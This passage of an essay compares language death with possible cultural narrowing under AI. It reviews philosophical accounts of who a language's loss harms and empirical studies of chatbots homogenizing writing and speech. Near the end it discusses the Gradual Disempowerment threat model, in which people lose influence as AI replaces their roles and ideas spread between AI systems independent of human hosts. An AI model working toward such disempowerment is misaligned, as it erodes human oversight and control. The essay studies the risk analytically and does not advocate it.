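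None of this shows that a group has a welfare of its own. The law may protect groups because their destruction is terrible for their members. If all the members of a chess club come to prefer bridge and close the club, nobody has reason to feel sorry for the club. Anyone who thinks that peoples are different from clubs in this respect has to explain how. Charles Taylor has argued that some goods are irreducibly social, and a language is a good example, since nobody can have a conversation alone. But this shows only that people enjoy the good together, not that anything besides those people enjoys it.

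It is also hard to say what has to survive for a people to survive. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, observes that cultures lack a rigid identity because people keep reconstructing them and mixing them with others. If speaking Kasabe was what made people Kasabe, the group ended when Bogon died, and no group was left to be worse off. This is the same puzzle as harming the dead, applied to a people instead of a person. If shared ancestry and a sense of belonging are enough, a people can flourish after mostly giving up its language, as the Irish have.

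The claim that a group is harmed is most convincing between these extremes, where a people still exists and is doing badly partly because of what it lost. The Crow and the Myaamia are plausible examples. But many members of such groups also feel the loss, so harm to the group is hard to separate from harm to them. Where nobody feels the loss, the descendants have often stopped thinking of themselves as a people, and there may be no group left to harm.

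Another danger of giving a group its own interest in a language is that its leaders could appeal to that interest against a member who prefers another language, such as a girl who wants to go to school in the city. Habermas objects to treating cultures like species because a tradition has to leave its heirs free to reject it, and his objection applies here too.

### Loss without a victim

The remaining possibility is that a language's death is bad even if it is bad for nobody. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. He distinguishes valuing a thing because of its special relation to oneself from valuing it as the particular valuable thing it is. García can value Taushiro in the first way, but a stranger who has never been to Peru can value it only in the second.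 This second kind of value could make the language's death bad even after everyone connected with it has gone.

The bias has limits. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, explains that it can be outweighed, and that it sometimes requires people to preserve a thing actively and not merely to refrain from destroying it. If x is the value of the existing thing and y the value of its replacement, the replacement is justified only when

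y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the extra weight that the existing thing has because it is this particular thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing language is worth 10 and its extra weight is 3. Something worth 11 would then not justify giving it up, although a person who simply wanted the most value would make the exchange. Something worth 14 would justify it.

For a language shift, it is unclear what y should include. Swahili exists whether or not Dahalo families adopt it, so their shift adds no new language. It may add schooling, work and friends, and those gains could easily exceed 13. But if the children could have had most of them while also speaking Dahalo, the gains from dropping Dahalo are much smaller. Cohen's bias therefore supports bilingual upbringing, where possible, more clearly than it supports refusing the larger language. The formula also requires a common scale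 for the value of a grammar and a wage, which nobody has.

Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition disagree about what justifies it, which matters when nobody feels a loss. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that there is reason to preserve valuable things because people become attached to those in their lives, and breaking the attachment hurts. That is a reason to keep Taushiro alive for García's sake, but it disappears once nobody is attached to the language. Quigley's account may be right about why people should not throw away their grandmother's ring, but it gives no reason to regret the death of Gaulish.

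On other accounts the reason doesn't depend on attachment. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. Neil Levy's view of languages as products of a certain kind of history fits this well. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) instead bases the reason on the thing's own features, partly to avoid a mere preference for the status quo. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, favours an "object-affecting" account. As the name suggests, it focuses on how the valuable thing itself is affected, which would come close to making the dead language the victim.

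All these accounts have to deal with the fact that existing languages replaced earlier ones. Kasabe, for example, may have driven out a language once spoken in the same area. A reason to protect whatever languages exist now would also have been a reason to protect that earlier one, and acting on it might have kept Kasabe from spreading. Each generation could consistently have good reason to keep the languages it has. But this history suggests that the reason can't be very strong, or almost every living language would be the result of a serious mistake.

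### Diversity and the comparison with species

The loss may also be bad because it leaves the world less diverse. The UN's Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity (2001) states that cultural diversity is as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature. Heyd doubts that this comparison gives the argument much support.

Heyd's main objection is that nobody can measure diversity without first deciding which differences matter. One supermarket might offer more kinds of soup, and another more brands of fewer kinds. Which has more variety depends on what the shopper cares about. So people who defend a way of life because it adds to diversity have already assumed that its particular differences are valuable, which makes their argument circular. Likewise, ten closely related languages may or may not be more diverse than three unrelated ones. Heyd also argues that there is no optimum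 level of diversity, because different purposes call for different amounts, and these cannot be ranked on a single scale.

Heyd grants that biologists have firmer categories, although they also have to choose which differences to count. The loss of variety within an ecosystem can threaten the survival of other species, but there is no similarly clear mechanism by which the death of Kasabe endangered the speakers of Mvop. While a foreign species or a powerful culture can upset an existing balance, he says deciding whether the new state is worse takes a further judgment.

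People who praise linguistic diversity don't apply the idea consistently either. Social Science Space points out that contact between languages also creates new varieties, which have a full structure and are spoken nowhere else. Many of their speakers are poor or belong to minorities. Yet hardly anyone campaigns to protect these varieties, and Singapore's government has campaigned against Singlish, the local form of English. If diversity were what mattered, Singlish should count for as much as an old language. People care more about old languages, which suggests that they value history, or righting an old wrong, and call it diversity.

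Heyd's doubts about measuring variety affect Søgaard's own view less, because Søgaard is concerned with the history that ended rather than the number of languages left. He compares the death of a language to the loss of a species because something that evolved gradually, and that hundreds of generations passed on, has gone for good. But a species ends when its last members die, whereas the families who spoke a language usually live on and speak another. Harrison says that language death resembles extinction only superficially, though he thinks a dictionary is as poor a substitute for a spoken language as a stuffed dodo is for a living population. A language can also sometimes return from its records, as Wampanoag did.

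Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, use thought experiments to consider the more general question of whether any kind of diversity is good in itself. A simple one for languages would compare two planets whose people are equally happy, one with a single language and the other with seven thousand. Many people would probably think the second planet better. But they are judging from outside and may be responding to how interesting it would be to visit. Someone who believes that nothing can be good unless it is good for somebody could explain the preference by this benefit to a visitor.

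### Knowledge that dies with a language

People also mourn the knowledge that disappears with a language. The Philosophers' Magazine notes that claims of such loss are common in the popular press and among people who work to revive languages, but that it is hard to say exactly what is lost. Harrison thinks a great deal is lost, but leaves open whether it is irreplaceable knowledge or common sense expressed in an unusual way. The answer probably varies from case to case. A biologist may learn nothing from a fish's name, while a detailed account of where the fish spawns could be valuable in any language.

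Knowledge of that second kind can survive if someone translates it in time. Connell preserved what linguists could learn from Kasabe about the history of Mambila, and García's database may do something similar for Taushiro. So if knowledge is what matters, good records prevent much of the loss, even if the descendants don't speak the language. Records would do much less to preserve the speech acts that concern Nowak, because he thinks those acts fail when no hearer can recognise them.

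Even if a language's death is bad in one of these impersonal ways, that doesn't settle how much anyone should give up to prevent it. It would be hard to justify telling the Dahalo father that his sons should miss school so that the world can contain one more language. But strangers who value the language can pay for recordings, archives and voluntary lessons without imposing anything on the sons. The impersonal accounts support such efforts much better than they support any duty on parents, and they do so whether or not the descendants would have missed the language.

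The table lists whom each account treats as the victim, and what follows if no descendant regrets the loss.

| Account | Who is harmed | If no descendant regrets the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lost speech acts | Last speakers, especially those without another native language | They are still harmed, but the harm ends when they die |
| Isolation, alienation and extinction | People who live through the shift | They are still harmed, but descendants who are fully at home in the new language are not |
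| Frustrated hopes | Ancestors who worked for the language to continue | They are still harmed, perhaps more so if everyone has forgotten |
| Harm to a people | The group, if it still exists | The group may still be harmed, but a people that nobody identifies with may no longer exist |
| Existing value | Nobody, or perhaps the language itself | The loss is still bad, though greater gains could outweigh it |
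| Attachment | People attached to the language | The reason to preserve it ends with the last attached person |
| Diversity | Nobody | The loss is bad only if variety is good in itself or serves some other purpose |
| Knowledge | Nobody in particular, though later people might have used it | The loss is still bad unless someone recorded the knowledge |

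## What has been measured about culture under AI mediation

AI systems could narrow culture in two ways. People who go on speaking English or Hindi might come to write and talk more alike, because the same few chatbots suggest words to all of them. Those languages would keep their speakers but become less varied. Speakers of a small language such as Icelandic might also move to a large one because AI works better in it, which would be ordinary language shift with a new cause.

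Most of the research is about variety within a single language, usually English. Some researchers measure what chatbots write, others measure what people write with a chatbot's help, and a few measure what people say or write without one. Only the last kind of study can show that people themselves have changed. A student may hand in a chatbot's essay that resembles other students' essays and still write her next letter as she always did.

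### What chatbots write

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) explain why AI might make expression more uniform. A language model learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text, so it favours common continuations over rare ones. That text overrepresents English and the views of well-off people in rich countries. Developers train the model further on human ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful but less varied in style. People reuse what it writes, and some of that text becomes training data for later models, so the cycle repeats.

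*Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the review in March 2026. Grimmett calls it an opinion paper in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from the university where the three work. The label seems right, because Sourati and colleagues often move from evidence about models to claims about people. For instance, they cite Alvero and colleagues, who found that AI-written college application essays resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less than human ones, but this finding is about how a chatbot writes, not how applicants write. Sourati and colleagues also report that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, but pasted chatbot output could explain the whole decline, since readers can't tell from a post whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked the long-term effects of relying on these tools.

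Using a different company's chatbot may not add much variety. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Each chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Adjusting the settings to make the chatbots more random produced nonsensical sentences.

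### Texts that people write with AI help

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects estimates of how much scientific writing has passed through language models. By one estimate, researchers used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical research. By September 2024, the estimated share of AI-modified content had reached 22 percent in computer science papers and 9 percent in both mathematics papers and the *Nature* family of journals. These figures are two years old, and they measure only the use of language models, not any loss of variety in the writing.

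In the broadest measurement of lost variety, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working alone. Ideas, designs and texts made with AI were more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the same work, reports an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece made with AI would score higher for similarity than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

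The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they listed uses for a paperclip. A small effect also appeared in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who could get ideas for short stories from a language model wrote better stories individually, but the stories were less varied as a group. No single writer has a reason to give up this help, because only someone who read all the stories would notice the loss of variety.

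*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) looked for differences between cultures by asking 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the other was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of the participants received short suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas.

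Agarwal and colleagues converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how close each pair of essays was, with 1 as the closest. The average score between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. AI moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unaided style more than it moved Americans' writing towards Indians'. A program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6 percent of the time for unaided essays and 83.5 percent for those written with AI. For the emails, which mention no dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 percent without AI to 60 percent with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

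The essays show what was lost. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, putting out earthen lamps and honouring cows, while one who used AI wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and happiness. Three of the 36 Indians who used AI chose sushi as a favourite food, and none of those who wrote without it did.

These results come from only 118 people. The similarity tests treated each of the nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Variety did not fall on every measure, however. With AI, the Indians' essays repeated fewer words, making their vocabulary as varied as the Americans'.

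Agarwal and colleagues did not ask the Indian participants to write again without suggestions, so their experiment shows how a writing tool affects a text but not whether people who used it would describe Diwali differently to a friend.

### What people do without the tool

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation as they can into an essay. They have since extended their data to April 2026. They used software to select unscripted conversation, which left 824,634 episodes and 737,083 hours of English talk.

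To find the words ChatGPT favours, the researchers asked several OpenAI models to polish texts that people had written before its release, and noted which words became more common. "Delve" was at the top of the list. They then estimated how often podcasters would have used each word if ChatGPT had never existed. For each estimate, they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a mixture whose use had followed the same trend as the word in question until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The table shows how far the use of "delve" departed from this estimate.

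| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, "delve" was already slightly below the estimate in the earlier period. The rise was clearest where people were most likely to read AI-written text, as we would expect if ChatGPT caused it. The fall began around the middle of 2024, when people had started to mock "delve" as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI had released a new free model. OpenAI's later models also use the word much less.

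Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Some, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common. Podcasters may have dropped only the word they noticed. But OpenAI changed its models at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether podcasters avoided the word or just came across it less often.

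Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 native English speakers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot consistently used one of two words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect was similar in size to the one people have on each other's word choice, but a chatbot can influence millions of people at once.

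This is the best evidence that AI changes how people speak when they are not using it, but it is weaker evidence of homogenization. Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, so podcasters seem to have gained words such as "meticulous" without losing others. Speech would become more uniform only if the new words displaced old ones, or if groups that used to talk differently adopted the same ones.

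Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, also studied podcasts and found a smaller and less certain change. They compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology shows before and after 2022. Words associated with AI became roughly 23 percent more common on average, while their synonyms barely changed. But only five of the 20 words rose by a statistically significant amount, and two fell. "Delve" rose from about 31 uses to about 50, which could be chance. For each show, they used the same number of episodes from both periods, but some shows' episodes had grown longer. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21 percent of the words before 2022 and 31 percent afterwards, so part of the change may reflect his guests. Anderson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change.

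Their results also show why writing is a poor guide to people's habits. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025), a position paper on language technology, cites a study by Kobak and colleagues in which "crucial" became much more common in PubMed abstracts after chatbots arrived. In the podcasts, the word became about a quarter less common. Scientists were presumably accepting it from a chatbot without starting to say it.

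Both podcast studies are about single words, while *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. For a week, 61 college students did two creative tasks a day, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and 31 of the students used ChatGPT on the days in between. A month later, all of them listed uses for a sponge without help.

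The students who used ChatGPT produced more novel and useful ideas while they had it, but mostly lost this advantage as soon as they no longer had it. Their ideas also became more alike, and stayed that way. On the first day, the average similarity between students' ideas was 0.35 in one group and 0.36 in the other. A month after the experiment, it was 0.39 among those who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 among the others.

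If that result is right, five days with a chatbot affected how people think for at least a month. But it comes from one short task in a small preprint that is inconsistent about whether the ideas for the sponge differed in novelty. Only 31 students had used ChatGPT, so a few with similar ideas could account for much of the gap. De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at the few studies that gave people new tasks after they stopped using AI, and found signs that the effect carries over, though they told Dolan that this evidence is preliminary. Nobody has tested whether the effect lasts for years or reaches children who grow up among people who use AI.

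### What long use could lead to

Without long-term data, researchers can only work out what would follow from certain assumptions. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of writers who repeatedly use AI. It represents a writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as how likely she is to choose one construction over another. If p is her style now, r the style she would prefer and q the AI's style, then after each round of use her style becomes

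(1−α)·p + α·[(1−λ)·r + λ·q]

Here α is how quickly she adapts, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly rewards for conforming pull her towards the AI. However slowly she adapts, she ends up at

(1−λ)·r + λ·q

Suppose one writer prefers to use a construction 80 percent of the time, another prefers to use it 20 percent of the time, and the AI uses it 90 percent of the time. If λ is one half, the first writer ends up using it 85 percent of the time and the second 55 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30. The gap closes completely only if λ is 1.

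Companies might also retrain the AI on what the writers produce. In the example, if both writers count equally, the AI's own rate then drifts to 50 percent and the writers settle at 65 and 35, still 30 points apart. Retraining changes the style that everyone moves towards, but if everyone conforms equally, it does not change how far apart they end up. AI that adapts to each user can preserve more of the difference between them.

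Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for them as a group, because no writer considers how her distinctive style benefits others. The families in the valley of a hundred households faced a similar problem.

The model contains no data about people, and nobody has measured λ. It also assumes that each writer's preferred style never changes. If children instead adopted the style their parents ended up with as their own preference, and λ stayed at one half, the gap would halve with each generation, from 60 points to 30, then 15, then 7.5. The children would have no older preference to pull them back.

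### Other causes of uniformity

Much of what looks like AI's influence began earlier. Of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI in Agarwal and colleagues' study, 11 chose a public figure from outside India. Three chose Christmas as their favourite festival, though India has millions of Christians, so this need not be a foreign choice. Films, television, schooling in English and the internet had reached these people before any chatbot did. Agarwal and colleagues note that Indians who find paid work on an international website may know American culture better than most Indians do.

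Vanmassenhove gives older examples. The printing press helped standardise spelling and grammar and raised some dialects above others, and spell-checkers spread the spellings their makers included. Compulsory schools and national broadcasters taught whole countries a standard form of their language. Search engines may have narrowed reading as well. In a 2008 paper in *Science*, the sociologist James Evans found that as more journals went online, researchers cited fewer and more recent articles. He suggested that searching online led them quickly to the prevailing opinion, whereas browsing in print had exposed them to other work.

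These earlier causes don't explain all of the measured changes. Yakura and colleagues accounted for existing trends in their podcast study, and the change they found began when ChatGPT was released, not in the earlier months they tested. In the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to use AI or not, so films and schools can't account for the difference between the groups. But the history makes it hard to say how much uniformity AI will add to what would have happened without it.

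Technology has not always reduced variety. Vanmassenhove cites an analysis by Michel and colleagues of more than five million digitised books, which estimated that the English vocabulary grew by over 70 percent in about fifty years, a period that included the spread of television. She argues that generative AI is different because it writes the text itself instead of storing or correcting what people write. That is a plausible reason to expect a larger effect, but her paper has no new data showing one.

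### Small languages and the pull of English

AI systems usually work best in English. For its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI tested the model on a standard set of multiple-choice questions, machine-translated into other languages. GPT-4 answered 85.5 percent correctly in English, 76.5 percent in Icelandic and 62 percent in Telugu. Telugu has about 80 million speakers and Icelandic fewer than 400,000, so the gap with English did not depend simply on the number of speakers.

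Newer models do better in most languages, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored higher in Icelandic than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in English. But speakers are tempted to switch when a model does better in another language than in their own, so an Icelander who wanted the best answers in 2023 still had a reason to ask in English.

Icelanders have worried about this since before chatbots existed. In 2012 META-NET, a European network of language researchers, rated the software available for 30 European languages, and Icelandic was one of four that got the lowest rating in every area. In 2023 Iceland's government began working with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister, nevertheless warned in 2025 that AI and the dominance of English could wipe out the language in as little as a generation.

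Her warning is a forecast, and Icelandic children still learn Icelandic at home and at school. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has changed which language parents speak to their children in Iceland or anywhere else. Without that evidence, a gap in test scores shows only that people have a new reason to use English for some purposes. Many languages have survived among people who used a more widely spoken one at work.

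Most small languages are much worse off than Icelandic. Vanmassenhove cites a 2013 estimate by the linguist András Kornai that about 95 percent of languages face digital death, meaning their speakers will not carry them into online life. Companies give little attention even to some very large languages. According to a 2020 industry source she cites, Bengali ranked seventh by number of speakers but was not among the 50 languages companies most often translated their products into. Chatbots did not cause either problem, but they may make being left out a greater disadvantage.

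### Machine-translated text and small Wikipedias

Wikipedia may supply a large share of the online text in a small language, so developers are likely to train their models on it. If volunteers who don't speak the language fill its Wikipedia with machine translations, the next models learn the mistakes and produce more of them, which other volunteers can add to Wikipedia. A few bad articles matter little in English because native speakers have written so much other text.

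Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, many with machine translation. He asked for it to be closed, and in 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Jacob Judah reported this in *MIT Technology Review*. He also reported that volunteers working on four African languages guessed, without counting, that uncorrected machine translations made up 40 to 60 percent of the articles in their editions. Wikipedias in small languages had similar problems before generative AI. A simple program wrote most of the millions of articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and an American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote a large part of the Scots edition.

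Machine translation can also damage a language's grammar. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found in 2021 that translation systems usually turned the English "president" into the masculine French *président* rather than the feminine *présidente*. When they trained new systems on the output of earlier ones, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared altogether. French will keep the form because its speakers use it every day, but someone learning a language whose online text is mostly machine translation might never come across a rare form.

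All this evidence concerns text and software, so it does not show that any Greenlander speaks differently because of a bad Wikipedia article. Native speakers can probably recognise bad Greenlandic, but learners often cannot. The risk is greatest for a dormant language, such as Barngarla, because no native speaker is left to notice that a chatbot has made up a word.

### AI for recording and teaching small languages

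Similar technology can help the same languages. In 2018, about 2,500 people answered a public appeal from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, and recorded more than 300 hours of Māori sentences in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that transcribes spoken Māori, and it has kept control of the data instead of handing it to a large technology company. In 2025 Meta released software that can transcribe more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such system had covered before. Transcription is among the slowest parts of documenting a language, so this software could help linguists who have hours of recordings and only a few elderly speakers who can explain them.

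In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could learn Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, from a linguist's grammar of it. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, and hardly any of it is online. The researchers gave the models the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked them to translate new ones. The models did worse than a person who had studied the same materials. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model had reached about that person's level.

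Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the translated sentences and very little from the book's explanations of grammar. This suggests that people documenting a language with few speakers left would find it worth collecting many translated sentences, not just describing the grammar. It also means a model may translate well without having learned the rules a learner would want explained.

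Google Translate added 110 languages in 2024, including Manx, which enthusiasts on the Isle of Man have revived. Its last native speaker died in 1974. Nobody has shown that such tools increase the number of children who grow up speaking a language, and they could affect families in opposite ways. A shopkeeper who can serve tourists through a translation app has less need to raise her children in English, but the same app could let her grandson talk to her without learning her language.

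## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Until recently a language, a song or a custom could last only if people learned it and passed it on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on people has kept culture roughly in line with what they need, and that AI could end that dependence. It argues that people could also gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, even if no AI system tries to seize power, because machines would do one task after another better or more cheaply than people.

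The cultural loss that AI might cause has a lot in common with past language shifts. Parents give up a practice through choices that each make sense. Their children grow up happily with a replacement that serves most of the same purposes, and eventually nobody is left who could say what is missing. This has happened many times with replacements that came from other people, and it might happen more easily with a machine that costs almost nothing and already speaks the family's language.

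### How people hold a culture in check

Kulveit and colleagues treat people as the hosts of culture. Few people take up a custom that everyone dislikes, and a belief that ruins those who hold it tends to disappear with them. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from what is now South Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that the dead would return with finer herds and expel the British if the Xhosa first slaughtered their cattle and got rid of their grain. A cattle disease spreading at the time made the vision easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and tens of thousands of people starved. Hardly anyone believes the prophecy today, because it ruined the people who did.

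The need for healthy human believers only loosely limits how harmful an idea can be. An ideology that sends one group to kill another can last for centuries, since the believers survive. But the essay warns that even this limit would disappear for ideas that spread mainly between AI systems, because they would not need healthy human believers. It regards mass self-destruction as less likely than ideas that persuade people to use their resources to spread those ideas through AI.

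Kulveit and colleagues add that AI can change a culture faster than earlier technologies did, and that people may accept the result because they have never seen the alternative.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts part of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that culture has had to keep people productive and alive, and that this constraint would weaken if AI made human labour obsolete. But he expects people to remain the main audience for culture and to own great wealth. Since they strongly want to live, they could refuse to pay for a culture that harmed them. A commenter on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* answered that money doesn't protect anyone from bad ideas, because culture partly determines what people want.

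Language shift supports that answer. The Dahalo father's sons probably wanted to speak Swahili because they had grown up with it, and would have kept wanting to no matter how rich they became. Davidson's objection is strong against a culture that would kill its audience, but much weaker against a narrower culture that its audience enjoys.

Kasabe died even though Bogon's grandchildren lived among people who made their own culture and passed it on, and that culture served them. Language loss therefore shows that something valuable can disappear while people are still fully in charge of their culture, which is not the breakdown that Kulveit and colleagues fear most. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control could still worry about an unfelt loss, though that worry would be much smaller than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

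### Who has drawn the comparison

Kulveit and colleagues do not use language loss as a precedent. They come closest when they discuss the Indigenous cultures of North America. Several writers have made parts of the comparison between language loss and AI, but nobody seems to have published a full one.

The closest comparison is in *On Radical Preservation*, a letter from The Point's editors in the summer of 2026. They start from Lear's account of the Crow and suggest that our idea of merit could stop making sense, as counting coups did. People have always argued about who deserves praise, but those arguments assume that a person did the work. The editors think that if young people grow up with machines offering to do or share every task, insisting on doing it oneself will soon look like a hobbyist's preference, like using a typewriter. They think authenticity and expertise are vulnerable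 in the same way.

The Crow could no longer count coups because a government had stopped the wars in which coups were possible, but nobody has stopped people from writing their own essays. Chess is also a difficult case for the editors. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet people still play, admire strong players and despise cheats, so merit at chess still makes sense to them. The editors could reply that chess players compete in person under rules, while a reader usually can't tell who wrote an essay. That difference is real, but it suggests that the concept of merit will survive wherever people take the trouble to check who did the work.

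The typewriter comparison is more persuasive because something similar has happened to Irish, which many people value but few use every day. Writing without AI could also become something that people respect but seldom do.

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) applies the theory of language shift to AI, using the case of Hakka, a Chinese language whose speakers in Taiwan and elsewhere have been moving to larger languages. A chatbot that handles Hakka badly gives them another reason to switch. This is still language shift, with AI as a new cause, and it leaves open whether something similar could happen to people who keep their language.

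### A story that passes from a family to a machine

Ruth's mother, in the valley of a hundred families, knew a story about a miller who lied to his wife. Suppose that in the old language the word for "flour" also meant "lies", so when the miller came home covered in flour, the listener knew he was in trouble. After the family changed languages in 1950, she told Ruth the story in the national language. The joke no longer worked, so she had the wife find a letter in his coat. When Ruth told the story to Daniel, she moved the mill to a city bakery. When Daniel told it to Clara, she asked why the wife didn't just phone, and he had to make up an answer.

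Clara has never missed the joke about the flour because she doesn't know it existed. Her father did tell her a story he had heard from his mother, and he changed it to suit Clara.

Now suppose Clara has a son, Leo, in 2035. She comes home tired and asks an AI system to tell him a story, and it makes up a good one about Leo and his toy digger. It does the voices better than she can. Once she asks for the one about the miller, and the system tells a tidy version based on her description. After a few months Leo prefers the machine, and Clara doesn't mind. He hears far more stories than any of his ancestors did, and as an adult he would truthfully say that he had a happy childhood.

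When the family changed languages, it lost a joke and, for a time, easy conversation between Ruth and her grandmother. Leo loses neither of these because of the change of storyteller. If a linguist recorded the old language, the AI system might even be able to explain the joke to him, restoring a little of what the family lost in 1950. But Leo doesn't hear the story from somebody who heard it from her own father. He also never sees how an adult gets through a story she half remembers, which is probably how most people learn to tell one.

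Whether a child gains or loses depends a lot on what the machine replaces. Leo has gained if Clara would otherwise have put him to bed without a story, and he has lost very little if she still tells him one on Sundays. But a parent who switches language usually has less room for compromise, because a child who hears the old language only on Sundays will not learn to speak it.

### Feature by feature

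The table compares the two cases on eight features and gives a verdict on each.

| Feature | When a language dies | When AI takes over a practice | The AI case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasonable choices adding up | Each family that stops leaves the others fewer people to talk to | A family can usually carry on alone | Better |
| Choosers who differ from those who go without | Parents keep the language that their children never get | Parents choose the tool, and a company decides how it works | Worse, except where a state forced the shift |
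| Standard of comparison | It often goes with the last speakers | Older books, films and recordings remain | Better, though the change is harder to spot |
| Source of the replacement | Other people | A machine trained on what people wrote | Worse |
| Outside communities | Kasabe had none, Spanish has many | Some people and places do without AI | Better than for Kasabe, worse than for Spanish |
| Records for relearning | Often only word lists and a few recordings | A vast amount in a language people can read | Better |
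| Speed | Usually several generations | Possibly a few years | Worse for planning, better for noticing |
| Reach | Usually one people at a time | The same few companies in most countries | Worse |

The valley's last ten families could not keep their language alive because a language is of little use without other speakers. A story needs only a teller and a listener, so Clara could go back to telling Leo stories even if every other parent in the city used a machine. The pressure to use AI is greater where people compete. A student who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who use AI, and a composer may lose work to cheap generated music. One commenter on the Xhosa essay described much of gradual disempowerment as mundane and useful at each step and repugnant only in total, which fits the student and the composer better than Clara.

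As in language shift, the people who choose are not the ones who go without. Clara will always know how to tell a story, but Leo may never learn. He could still take up storytelling at thirty and become good at it, whereas people who start learning a language at thirty rarely come to speak it like natives.

But Clara shares the choice with a company. When Ruth's mother replaced the joke about the flour, she knew what she was leaving out and who was listening. The engineers who adjust an AI model have never met Leo, and one update could change the bedtime stories in millions of homes. Other families have had such choices made for them by worse people, including the officials who sent children to boarding schools, and unlike those families, Clara can turn the machine off.

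Relearning should be much easier than it was for the Barngarla or the Wampanoag, who had to rebuild a language from documents. If people in 2080 want to know how their great-grandparents wrote before chatbots, they can read millions of books in a language they already know. They will find it harder to recover habits that nobody wrote down, such as how a parent told a story to a child who kept interrupting.

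These records will probably survive, but people might see no reason to look at them because they may not realise that their language has changed. A speaker of Mvop who hears a recording of Kasabe knows at once that it is another language. But English that has drifted towards a chatbot's habits is still English, and hardly anyone in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed anything odd about the chatbot's words.

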